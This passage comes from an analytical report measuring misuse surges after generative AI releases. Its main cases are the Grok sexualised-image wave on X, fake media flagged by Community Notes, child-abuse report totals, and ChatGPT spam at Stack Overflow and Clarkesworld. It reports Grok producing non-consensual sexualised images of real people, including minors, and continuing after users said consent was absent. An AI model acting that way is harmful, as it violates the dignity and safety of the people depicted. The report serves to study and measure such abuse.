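The model's mistakes distort the count more for the rare category. If the model wrongly put one in 1,000 other images into the category for children, about 20 of the 101 would be false alarms. At a rate of one in 200, nearly all 101 could be false alarms. Checking the 101 by hand would remove false alarms, but it would not find pictures of children that the model had missed.

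*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris-based non-profit AI Forensics, provides a partial check on CCDH's estimate. Bouchaud collected another 20,000 Grok images, from 25 December to 1 January, and used an AI model to pick out those that seemed to show people aged 18 or under. Bouchaud then checked these by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing. The gap between 30 and CCDH's 101 is too large to be chance in samples of this size. But the periods only partly overlap, CCDH's category was broader, and Bouchaud didn't claim that the collection represented all of Grok's output. I therefore trust "thousands" more than "23,000".

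CCDH also defined "sexualised" broadly, so its figure of 3 million does not count only nude or pornographic images. According to Conger and colleagues, an image qualified if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An ordinary beach photograph or Musk's picture of himself could qualify under this definition.

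CCDH's figure of 3 million sexualized images does not show how many were non-consensual. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests and did not determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some people may have edited their own pictures. However, Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were to someone else's post. That figure includes replies that only asked Grok a question, but self-editing is still unlikely to account for much of the total. Bouchaud also recognised public figures in only 6% of the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

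CCDH's estimate has no baseline because its period began on the reported launch date. For measuring a wave, this is the most important omission. Conger and colleagues partly fill the gap, finding that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold rise. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women.

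Nobody has published the number of sexualised images in the earlier nine days, but it was at most 311,762. Even if all 311,762 images from that period were sexualised pictures of women, the excess would still be about 1.5 million.

### Why the counts differ

Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model detected women and the other sexual content, and the journalists checked a selection by hand. They judged at least 41% of Grok's posts to be sexualised images of women and applied that share to the 4.4 million.

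Two other counts of the surge each cover a single day. Peryton Intelligence, a company that studies online hate, counted the 199,612 requests on 2 January, according to Briefly. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, according to The Star.

| Count | Period | What it covers | Result | Average per day |
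|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women and children | 3.0 million | 273,000 |
| New York Times | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| Peryton Intelligence | 2 January | Requests | 199,612 | 199,612 |
| Oh | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |

The gap between CCDH's estimate of 3.0 million sexualized images and the Times's estimate of 1.8 million mostly disappears when the comparison covers only women. CCDH's total includes almost two million images of women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH also covered two more days, and the Times's estimate was deliberately cautious. The two groups used different AI models and different samples, so their agreement is good evidence that the number of sexualized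 images of women was close to two million.

Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. She calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share applies to the same 24 hours, Grok posted about 189,000 images of all kinds that day. The Times' total implies an average of 489,000 a day. Output may have more than halved since the peak, or Oh's method may have captured only some of the images. The second seems more likely, because X's head of product said on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

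Peryton's figure has a similar problem. Its count of requests on the busiest day is lower than CCDH's daily average of sexualised images. Peryton may have searched only for particular kinds of request, or some requests may have produced several images. The figure is therefore useful for dating the peak to 2 January, but not for counting the abusive images made that day.

Early estimates were much lower and gave a poor idea of the surge's eventual size. The AI-detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the stream of images it observed, according to Indicator. The Times' estimate averages 139 a minute over the nine days. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and the surge was only starting.

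### How Grok compared with other sites

Oh also compared Grok with the five other leading websites for such images, which "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour". heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* takes 79 to be the total for all five sites, which would make Grok's output 85 times theirs. But the wording could also mean 79 per site, or 395 in total, which would make Grok's output 17 times theirs.

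Either way, Grok was far ahead of the sites in the comparison. Its lead over undressing tools in general may have been smaller, because some of them give images only to the person who requested them, and outside researchers can't count those images.

Conger and colleagues also compare the surge with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its most popular in 2023. Grok posted several times as many sexualised images of women on an average day of the surge. However, a sexual video is usually more explicit than a picture of someone in a bikini, so the comparison measures volume, not harm.

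### Did the release cause the surge?

Growth in use, a shared trigger and imitation could each have contributed. Growth in the number of people on X explains very little, because the site already had a huge audience, which can't have grown fourteenfold in a week. More people used Grok to make pictures, each person requested more of them, or both. Most of those pictures were sexualised by CCDH's definition, so the abuse was not a by-product of a larger volume of ordinary image-making.

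Many people took part. The 20,000 images that Bouchaud collected came from 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 each. Some accounts may have been much more active than average, and users may have made more images outside the collection, but a handful of very active users could not have produced this pattern.

Grok had been able to undress people in images since at least May 2025, and Spicy Mode had been available for weeks or months, so the ability alone was not enough to cause a surge of this size. If the editing feature contributed, it did so by making existing abuse easier or drawing attention to it. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, told Bloomberg that Grok stood out because it was free and had built-in distribution, The Star reports. Both were already true before the surge, so they help explain its size better than its timing.

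The timing of the surge fits two events in late December. Grok's image-editing feature probably launched on the 29th, and Musk shared his picture on the 31st, the day Conger and colleagues say interest "exploded". The peak came only two days later, as would be expected if many users were reacting to the same event.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many images Grok posted between the two events. CCDH's total of 4.62 million starts on 29 December, while the Times' total of more than 4.4 million starts on 31 December. If both groups counted the same way, Grok posted up to 220,000 images on 29 and 30 December, or 110,000 a day. Those two days fall within the nine days before Musk's picture, so subtracting their images from the nine-day total of 311,762 leaves about 92,000 for the previous week, or 13,000 a day.

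| Period | Images per day, if the Times' total was 4.40 million | Images per day, if it was 4.49 million |
|---|---|---|
| 22–28 December | 13,000 | 26,000 |
| 29–30 December | 110,000 | 65,000 |
| 31 December–8 January | 489,000 | 499,000 |

On these figures, output had already multiplied before Musk shared his picture, and it multiplied again afterwards. How much of the rise belongs to each step depends heavily on rounding, as the two columns show, and also on how CCDH and the Times counted. Still, it would be wrong to attribute the whole surge to either Musk or the feature alone.

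Musk's picture also makes it hard to separate a shared trigger from imitation, because many people saw it at about the same time and it gave them an example to copy. Grok posted every later picture publicly underneath somebody's photograph, so those were examples too.

Both ends of the surge show clearer signs of imitation. The requests The Quint found built up over almost two weeks, from one on 17 December to hundreds by 30 December. On 7 January, Futurism notes, users started making pictures of women in Nazi-themed swimwear. Many people are unlikely to have thought of something so specific independently in the same week.

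My best guess is that a small, imitative trend was already growing when the feature and Musk's picture brought it to a mass audience. X could test this with its own records. Hourly counts of requests, separated into those made with the editing button and those made by mentioning Grok, would show whether the launch had an effect. Comparing users who had seen Musk's picture with those who hadn't would help measure his influence.

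### What the restrictions changed

Limiting Grok's account to paying users significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. But paying users could still undress people in images, and Futurism notes that Grok's website still made such pictures for free. Free users could also still reach the editing button on X.

X said that under the restrictions of 14 January, Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid and wherever they lived. Grok would also refuse to generate pictures of real people in such clothing where those pictures were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in somewhat less revealing outfits.

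AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of the images from the turn of the year but in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Since the total number of images also fell, the number of these pictures must have dropped by more than four-fifths from its peak. The surge on X therefore meets the definition of a misuse wave, with a clear rise and a large decline.

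The decline can't all be due to the restrictions of 14 January, because AI Forensics took its second sample as X was announcing them. It may have happened because the limit on free users drove away the people most interested in undressing strangers, because xAI tightened its filters before saying so, or because people were tiring of the joke, but no count shows which.

Some of the abuse may also have moved out of public view. The restrictions on X did not cover the separate Grok app and website, where AI Forensics found that users could make far more explicit images. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children. Most of what people make on the app and website is private. Heise online explains that researchers working with the magazine Wired could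 see some of it only because Google had indexed the pages. This evidence shows that the abuse happened, but not whether it increased as the public images declined.

By 19 March, xAI had restricted image generation on the app and website to paying subscribers. But Reuters found that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In October 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, announced that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had stopped users in the UK from generating, viewing or sharing pornographic content on the separate Grok service.

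Older pictures could also stay online. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported two altered pictures of her and got no reply. When she reported another post by one of the users responsible, X found no violation of its rules, according to The Star.

### The investigations by late 2026

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026, and all three restored access by 1 February. Investigations took much longer. Ofcom opened one into X on 12 January and in October still had not issued a provisional finding. It said then that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had met its legal duties.

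The European Commission's inquiry was also unfinished in early December 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called it a "critical stress test" of the law on online platforms. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reported a €120 million fine against X under the same law, but the Commission imposed it in December 2025, before it opened the Grok inquiry. A separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the week Vergnolle was writing.

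Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February. Musk did not attend a hearing in April, and prosecutors said his absence would not stop their inquiry. Canada's Privacy Commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

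## Counts of fake images and videos before and after releases

Few tools post their output publicly as Grok did, so researchers usually use other records, such as corrections that users attach to misleading posts, articles by fact-checkers, and reports to child-protection hotlines. These records cover several years and many releases, but they were not designed to measure the effect of a release.

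### How a before-and-after study works

A before-and-after study, which statisticians call an interrupted time series, estimates the baseline from the counts before a release. The simplest version fits a straight line to those counts and extends it past the release date. To look for a wave, a researcher can add a jump that fades:

**count on day t = a + b·t + c·e^(−(t − T)/τ)**

The line a + b·t is the baseline. The last term applies only from the release date T onwards. In that term, c is the excess on the first day and τ is the number of days the excess takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. A τ of one week would mean a short wave. If τ is so long that the excess barely shrinks, the release led to a lasting step. (Abuse that takes several days to build up needs a differently shaped curve.)

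The counts have to be frequent enough to show the wave. Suppose a platform normally has 100 abusive posts a day, and a release multiplies that by ten for three days. The monthly total rises from 3,000 to 5,700, which is easy to notice, but the yearly total rises by only 7%. If abuse only doubles, for five days, the monthly total rises by 17%, and ordinary variation could hide the increase.

The researcher should also choose the release date before looking at the counts. Companies often launch a model in stages, so someone who spots a surge and then searches for a nearby launch will usually find one. The researcher can check the result by repeating the analysis for dates on which no company released anything. If many of those dates show an equally large jump, the original jump is weak evidence that the release had an effect.

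A comparison series helps to rule out causes that affect all the counts at once. Suppose posts with AI-generated images rise by 50% in the month after a release, while posts with conventionally edited images rise by 20%. The 20% rise may have occurred only because people are reporting more of everything. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 leaves a 25% rise specific to AI images. This works only if the release doesn't affect the comparison series. If people who used to edit photographs by hand switch to the new model, the count of edited images will fall and the calculation will exaggerate the effect.

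### The CONVEX study of posts on X

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) counted fakes using X's Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes. X displays a note under the post once enough raters with different political views find it helpful.

The researchers began with about 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that called a post misleading. They picked out those that mentioned images or videos and downloaded the posts. Their dataset, CONVEX, contains 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for videos, about 152,000 in total. There are fewer separate posts than pairs, because one post can have several notes.

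Each pair falls into one of three categories: real pictures with a false description ("miscaptioned"), edited pictures and AI-generated pictures. One label came from keywords in the note, such as "photoshopped" or "AI-generated". Another came from Gemma 3, an AI model that examined the post, the picture and the note. If the two labels disagreed, Gemma 3 labelled the pair again with the keyword label as a hint, and the pair received the majority label. About 16% of the image pairs and 13% of the video pairs were AI-generated, while most of both were miscaptioned.

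The researchers then checked 600 pairs by hand, 100 for each category of image and video. The automatic labels agreed with theirs for 91% to 95% of the images and 87% to 91% of the videos, depending on the category. With only 100 pairs per category, the 87% for AI-generated videos has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points. The automatic labels are accurate enough to detect large changes, provided the error rate stays about the same over time.

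Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated material increased steadily and has recently grown faster, especially videos. The number of AI images rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025. They report that surges "often align with major generative model releases". For images, they name DALL-E 3, the arrival of GPT-4o's image generator in ChatGPT's free version, and Google's Nano Banana Pro. For videos, they name Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1.

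### Did the releases cause the surges?

The paper describes this as a correlation and reports no formal test of it. When releases are frequent, surges can easily match them by chance. The monthly image series runs for 33 months, from May 2023 to January 2026. If there were ten notable image releases in that time, the release months and the months right after them would cover 20 of the 33 months, assuming no overlap. If a surge in any of those months counts as a match, three surges at random times would all match a release about one time in five.

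Monthly counts also can't separate the effects of releases that come close together. Google released Veo 3.1 about two weeks after Sora 2, so most of the first effects of both would appear in the October 2025 total. Among the video notes that named an AI system, 37% mentioned Sora and 4% mentioned Veo. This suggests that Sora contributed more, although its visible watermark made its videos easier to identify.

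Changes in how volunteers write notes are another possible cause. X began letting contributors attach notes to images on 30 May 2023, at first only for those with a high enough rating, Gizmodo reported, so the image series starts just as the system was changing. Volunteers may also have become more suspicious of AI. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024), a study of art forums on Reddit, found that posts that openly used AI peaked in August 2022, but comments accusing others of using it began to rise only months later. CONVEX includes accusations that other volunteers never confirmed. About 70% of the posts with AI images had no note on which raters agreed.

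The number of edited pictures in CONVEX provides a rough comparison. It stayed fairly stable while the number of AI-generated pictures increased, so a general rise in note-writing can't explain the whole trend. Volunteers may have started paying more attention to AI in particular, which could easily happen in the weeks after a heavily publicised launch.

The researchers could not download posts that users had deleted or that belonged to suspended accounts. Because older posts have had longer to disappear, this would make the growth look steeper than it was. AI images have also become harder to recognise. Without any notes, Gemma 3 identified 82% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 62% of those from late 2025. It had more help when labelling CONVEX, but it may still have missed more of the recent fakes, which would make the growth look smaller.

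I think AI fakes on X really have increased, and Sora 2 probably contributed to the surge in videos. But the paper doesn't show that any of the surges was a misuse wave, because it doesn't give a baseline for each release or measure how far the counts fell afterwards. Daily counts should be possible, since the dataset is public and half of the noted AI posts received their first note within about 12 hours. Those counts would still miss much of the abuse that deceives nobody, including most of Grok's sexualised pictures, because volunteers write the notes to correct misleading posts.

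### Choosing a date for DALL-E 3

Chrysidis and colleagues match one rise in AI images to the "public release of DALL-E 3 (August 2024)". But OpenAI made DALL-E 3 available to paying ChatGPT users in October 2023, and Microsoft offered it free through Bing the same month. In August 2024, OpenAI began letting people without a ChatGPT subscription make a few images a day.

Interest in the model had risen after the original launch. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of online creative communities, found that mentions of DALL-E in one type of discussion rose from 6 in September 2023 to 211 in October, then fell to 68 by December. October 2023 is the natural date to test if novelty drives misuse, while August 2024 makes sense if misuse rises when a tool becomes free to a much larger group. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but a researcher who can choose between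 the dates after seeing the data has two chances to find a match.

Black Forest Labs also released Flux, a family of image models, in August 2024, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that people then began creating models for deepfakes of particular individuals at a faster pace. That month, X gave its paying users an image generator based on Flux, which seems at least as relevant to fakes on X as a small free allowance in ChatGPT. The United States was also in the middle of a presidential campaign.

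GPT-4o's image generator also has two possible release dates, though they are closer together. Paying users got it in the last week of March 2025, but Chrysidis and colleagues date the release to April, when it reached the free version. In monthly counts, a difference of about a week is enough to move the release from one data point to the next.

### The peak of March 2023

*The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024), an earlier study of Community Notes, found something closer to a wave. It identified 556 posts with AI-generated pictures or videos between December 2022 and September 2023. The share of noted posts that contained AI material rose by 393% from February to March 2023, to more than 0.6%, then settled at around 0.2% from June to September. The February share must have been roughly 0.12%, so the share fell most of the way back but stayed above its earlier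 level.

The timing of the surge fits the release of Midjourney V5, an image generator, on 15 March. Corsi and colleagues attribute much of the surge to a few viral pictures made with the model in the following week, including Pope Francis in a puffer jacket and Donald Trump under arrest. Because the researchers could trace these pictures to the new model, the evidence for a link is stronger than timing alone.

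News events also contributed to the peak. The Decoder's *Fake images of Trump's arrest herald the Deepfake era* dates those pictures to around 20 March, when many people expected Trump's arrest, which gave them more reason to make or share such images. The fake images of the Pope in a jacket had no such news behind them, so the expected arrest can't explain the whole peak.

The count also measures posts rather than people who made fakes. If hundreds of users share the same picture of the Pope, the count rises even though only one person used Midjourney to make it. Most of the material in the study was harmless or satirical. The peak is good evidence of a short surge in AI pictures after a release, but weaker evidence that many people misused the model.

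### Why two studies of fact-checks disagree

*AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a Google-led study, also found that AI-generated images increased rapidly from around the start of 2023. For the study, 83 trained raters classified about 136,000 English-language fact-checks, with data up to November 2023. AI-generated images had been a tiny share of manipulated images, but by the end of that period they were nearly as common as conventional photo edits.

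*Image, Tell me your story!* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) reported that fake images were still a "stable and low share" of the images in its dataset. The dataset contained 1,676 images from three fact-checking organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan, and ended in December 2023.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies calculated different shares. Dufour and colleagues measured AI images as a share of images whose content someone had altered or invented. Tonglet and colleagues measured fake images as a share of all the images in their collection, most of which were real photographs with false descriptions. Suppose 15% of fact-checked images have altered or invented content. If AI images grow from almost none of that group to 30% of it, the first study's measure rises sharply, but AI images still make up only 4.5% of all fact-checked images.

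A change of that size would be hard to see in the smaller dataset. It has about 500 images from the last 15 months, or 33 a month, so a share of 4.5% would mean one or two AI images in a typical month. "Fake" also doesn't mean AI-generated in that study. One example is a picture of a giant skeleton that an artist made for a digital art competition. GPT-4 assigned the categories, and the reported accuracy check covered other information, such as each image's date and location.

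Geography may also matter. The largest sources in the Google-led study were the American sites Snopes and PolitiFact, and new image generators may have reached misinformation in the United States earlier than in East Africa. Tonglet and colleagues cite the larger study's finding that AI images were increasing. The larger study is better evidence on whether AI images increased in 2023, while the smaller one shows that they remained a minor part of the problem in some places.

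Neither study can link the rise to a particular release. Dufour and colleagues averaged their data over 120 days, so if each point represents the middle of its window, a jump in mid-March would start to appear in mid-January. They also found that fact-checkers' attention had changed. The average number of fact-checks per AI image rose sharply in early 2023, then quickly fell to about the level for other edited images. The researchers removed duplicate images from their main count, so ten articles about the Pope's jacket counted as one fake. But that can't correct for fact-checkers choosing to investigate AI images they would previously have ignored.

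### Yearly totals from child-protection organisations

Yearly totals show the largest percentage increases but are the least useful for identifying waves. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and technology companies. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the CyberTipline received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

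The 67,000 reports could have come in at about 183 a day all year, climbed steadily from 13 a day to about 350, or stayed at 13 a day for eleven months and averaged more than 2,000 a day in the other month. Only the last pattern contains a wave. *Video Deepfake Abuse* nevertheless cites the rise from 2023 to 2024 when discussing the surge that followed the image-generation breakthroughs of 2022. A rise that long after the breakthroughs could reflect slow adoption, newer models or better reporting.

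NCMEC also changed its reporting form in October 2023 to let companies mark files as AI-generated, so 2024 was the first full year with that option. Companies rarely used it. By the end of 2025, they had marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff had identified more than 158,000.

The total for 2025 includes many reports that do not concern AI-generated abuse at all:

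| Type of report, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no information investigators could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without text prompts | More than 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what kind | More than 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and using prompts to try to generate abuse material | More than 30,000 |
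| Abuse material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

Amazon filed about 380,000 of the nearly half a million "AI" reports in the first half of 2025, after scanning data it planned to use for training AI models. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, according to Stanford CIS, a centre that studies internet law. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reports that Amazon also deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced many false positives. Without Amazon's reports, the total for 2025 is about 400,000, roughly six times the 2024 figure instead of 22 times.

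The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) reported an even larger percentage increase in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). It found 13 realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, a rise of 26,362%. The absolute increase is alarming, but the percentage depends heavily on the small 2024 count. If analysts had found one more video that year, the rise would have been 24,471%.

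Later IWF figures in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* allow a comparison of videos with still images. The 2024 image figures below are the two-year total minus the 2025 counts and the 13 videos.

| AI material the IWF identified | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | Down by about a third |
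| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |

Images and videos together rose by only 14%, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) suggest that offenders may have switched from images to videos as open-weight video models became available in 2025. The fall in still images fits that explanation. But the IWF warns that its counts depend on where its analysts search and what the public reports.

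The Japan Times reported that the IWF found two AI videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. Subtracting these from the yearly totals leaves 11 for the second half of 2024 and about 2,150 for the second half of 2025. The biggest jump therefore came between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the count rose again after that. This looks more like lasting growth than a wave, but half-yearly counts would not show short waves within each period.

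In October 2026, the IWF said it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to a headline on *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Those six months include most of the Grok surge. Weekly counts would show whether the increase was concentrated in January or continued through the spring.

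## Spam, fraud and cybercrime after language-model releases

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that writes prose and computer code, on 30 November 2022. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) reports that the programming site Stack Overflow banned answers written with it five days later. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories on 20 February 2023 because it could no longer cope with the machine-written ones. Unwanted answers and stories are a mild form of abuse because they mostly waste people's time, but they are much easier to count than fraud.

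### Stack Overflow: a quick rise and a long fall

Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* reports that moderators of the programming question-and-answer site saw an influx of ChatGPT's answers, which looked convincing but were often wrong. Many people were trying out the chatbot and posting its answers without the expertise to check them. The site had no specific rule against AI before the moderators introduced one.

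Staff later estimated how many answers were pasted from chatbots, as Philippe explains in *GPT on the platform*. The site saves a draft whenever someone pauses while typing an answer. A person who pastes in a finished answer leaves few drafts, so an unusually large number of answers with few drafts suggests that people are pasting from a chatbot. The method can't identify individual chatbot answers, because some people always write their answers elsewhere and paste them in, but it gives a rough weekly total.

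That total was about 700 from January to March 2023, or 2.5% of all answers. By June it had fallen by almost 90%, to between 70 and 100. Staff had worried that the number would settle at 700, so the December peak was presumably higher, though Philippe doesn't give a figure for it. This looks like a misuse wave because it started within days, from a baseline near zero, and later declined sharply.

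The decline is in some doubt because moderators were still suspending many people. Among users who posted three or more answers in a week, the share suspended within three weeks rose from about 0.4% before the ban to 6.6% after it. Philippe calculated that if each suspended user had posted just three generated answers, the site should have been receiving at least 330 a week, over three times the estimate. He thought the moderators were probably suspending many innocent people.

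The count based on drafts could also have been too low, because anyone who edited ChatGPT's text on the site before posting it would have saved more drafts and looked like an ordinary writer. If the method missed the same share of generated answers throughout, the percentage decline would still be correct. The decline would be overstated only if users became better at hiding their use of ChatGPT, which they had good reason to do once moderators began suspending people.

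AI detectors couldn't reliably identify generated answers. Staff ran one on 500 answers from before ChatGPT's release, and at its standard threshold it wrongly flagged about 18% of them. At that rate, if 2.5% of answers were generated and the detector caught them all, humans would still have written seven out of eight flagged answers.

Several things could have caused the decline. The ban and the suspensions deterred or removed people, and the site raised the wait between new users' first posts from three minutes to 30. Some people had probably also satisfied their curiosity. The site where people posted the text imposed all these restrictions, which matters because a language model's provider often can't see where its output ends up.

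### What vocabulary reveals about the other sites

Liu looked for traces of ChatGPT in 3.8 million answers posted between 2019 and 2024 on 170 sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. Together, 56 words that language models overuse became about 14% more common than expected from their trend before 2023. Liu compared this with 1,000 lists of equally frequent ordinary words. The largest rise among those lists was about 7%, so the 14% rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

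The 14% is the increase in the listed words' frequency, not the share of answers that people generated with a model. If a model uses these words ten times as often as humans do, generating 1.6% of answers would raise the words' frequency by 14%. If it uses them four times as often, the share would have to be almost 5%. (Both multiples are invented.) A single figure for the whole period also can't show a peak or a decline.

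The rise varied greatly between sites, even among those in the same network with similar rules. Liu found an increase of about 29%, relative to the ordinary words, on the third of sites where people edited the fewest answers soon after posting, and no change on the third where they edited the most. People on the heavily edited sites may have used ChatGPT less, or they may have removed the words it overuses. Liu couldn't observe who used ChatGPT, so couldn't separate these explanations.

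### Clarkesworld and Asimov's: a slower rise

Neil Clarke, the editor of Clarkesworld, bans people who submit plagiarised or machine-written stories. Fast Company (2023) gives his monthly totals of bans. Asimov's, another science-fiction magazine, didn't count machine-written stories separately, but Sheila Williams's editorial *CHAT GPT and Me* (2024) gives its total number of submissions.

| Month | Clarkesworld: bans | Asimov's: all submissions |
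|---|---|---|
| Typical month before ChatGPT | Fewer than 25 | Rarely above 700 |
| December 2022 | 50 | 712 |
| January 2023 | Just under 120 | 899 |
| February 2023 | More than 500 by the 20th | 1,088 |

A twentyfold rise at one magazine, with a simultaneous rise at another, is hard to explain without ChatGPT, but it wasn't the only cause. Clarke told Quartz that suspicious submissions had started to rise just before its release, and some of his bans were for plagiarism by older methods.

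The extra stories sent to Clarkesworld seem to have come mostly from newcomers. In mid-February, Clarke wrote in *A Concerning Trend* (2023) that 38% of that month's submissions had led to bans. Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions?* (2023) quotes a reader who estimated from Clarke's graph that there had been nearly 350 bans so far. Those figures imply about 920 submissions, of which about 570 had not led to bans. The magazine normally received about 1,100 submissions a month, or 590 in 15 days, so its regular contributors were still sending stories at about the usual rate. If many of them had switched to ChatGPT, the number of submissions that did not lead to bans would have fallen.

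Unlike Stack Overflow's users, who were already on the site when ChatGPT appeared, these newcomers first had to learn that Clarkesworld existed and paid for stories. Clarke blamed websites and channels that promote "write for money" schemes, which favour magazines with high rates and no closing date for submissions. Williams also thought the senders had never heard of Asimov's until they found money-making advice online.

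The slow start and accelerating growth fit imitation better than a shared trigger. So does Clarke's observation that most of the fake submissions came from three countries, since a shared trigger should affect many countries at once. But the pay may have been more attractive in some countries than in others, which could also explain the concentration, and a popular guide could itself act as a shared trigger for everyone who read it that week.

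Closing submissions stopped the rise in generated stories at Clarkesworld only temporarily. When the magazine reopened in March 2023, it used software to divert suspicious stories into a separate queue, which Clarke checked himself. He wrote in May 2025 that the system had handled surges much worse than the one that had forced him to close, and that the number of generated stories now varied more from day to day. Clarke gives no dates for the surges, so they can't be matched with model releases.

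The kind of abuse has also changed. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the magazine's average monthly submissions, excluding stories that led to bans, rose by roughly 130 in a year to 1,233. Stories that Clarke suspected of being partly generated or machine-translated also rose by roughly 130 a month, enough to account for the whole increase. The early fakes were entirely machine-written and came mainly from outside the United States, but the US has since become the largest source. Clarkesworld's experience therefore looks like a lasting rise with spikes, which the magazine would have missed if it had stopped counting when the news coverage ended.

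### Talk about AI on criminal forums

Researchers often study fraud by reading what fraudsters say to each other. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the Tor anonymity network, for 32 AI-related expressions. The communities cover hacking, stolen cards, forged documents, money laundering and other parts of the fraud business. The researchers collected about 373,000 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026.

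Posts and comments that mentioned AI rose about twentyfold, from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards. Some increase was inevitable, because nobody could mention ChatGPT before it existed. Its name produced 375 matches, more than any other expression. Without them, at least 644 later mentions remain, about 18 a month, which is still a large rise. But many of the other products on the list were also new, and the forum's total activity varied enormously over the period. AI remained a minor topic even after the release, and only 0.30% of all posts and comments over the eight years mentioned it.

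These averages cover periods too long to show whether the rise was sudden or gradual, but there is a hint in the replies that AI's novelty drew attention. In the communities for stolen card data, posts about AI received a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. In the hacking community, where AI came up much more often, posts about it received no more attention than usual. Sundriyal and colleagues think people respond more to AI where it is still unusual. But the card communities had only 29 posts about AI, so a few lively discussions could have affected the result.

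Talk about AI also spread unevenly. The hacking community produced 62% of all mentions. The community about banks didn't mention AI until May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the one about money laundering didn't until February 2025. These two communities mentioned AI only three and five times, compared with about 19 and 33 if they had discussed it as often as the whole sample did. Their small size doesn't explain a gap that large, but the dates of the first mentions are weak evidence of when people began using AI. Someone who used a chatbot to write to a bank might have had no reason to tell the forum, or might have asked for help in the hacking community.

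### WormGPT and other advertised tools

Some sellers offer chatbots specifically for crime, under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Sundriyal and colleagues found 109 matches for five such names and concluded that these tools have a "measurable presence" on Dread. An advertisement, a question and a complaint about being cheated each count as a match, so the total is evidence that people knew the names, but not of how many people bought the tools or whether the tools worked.

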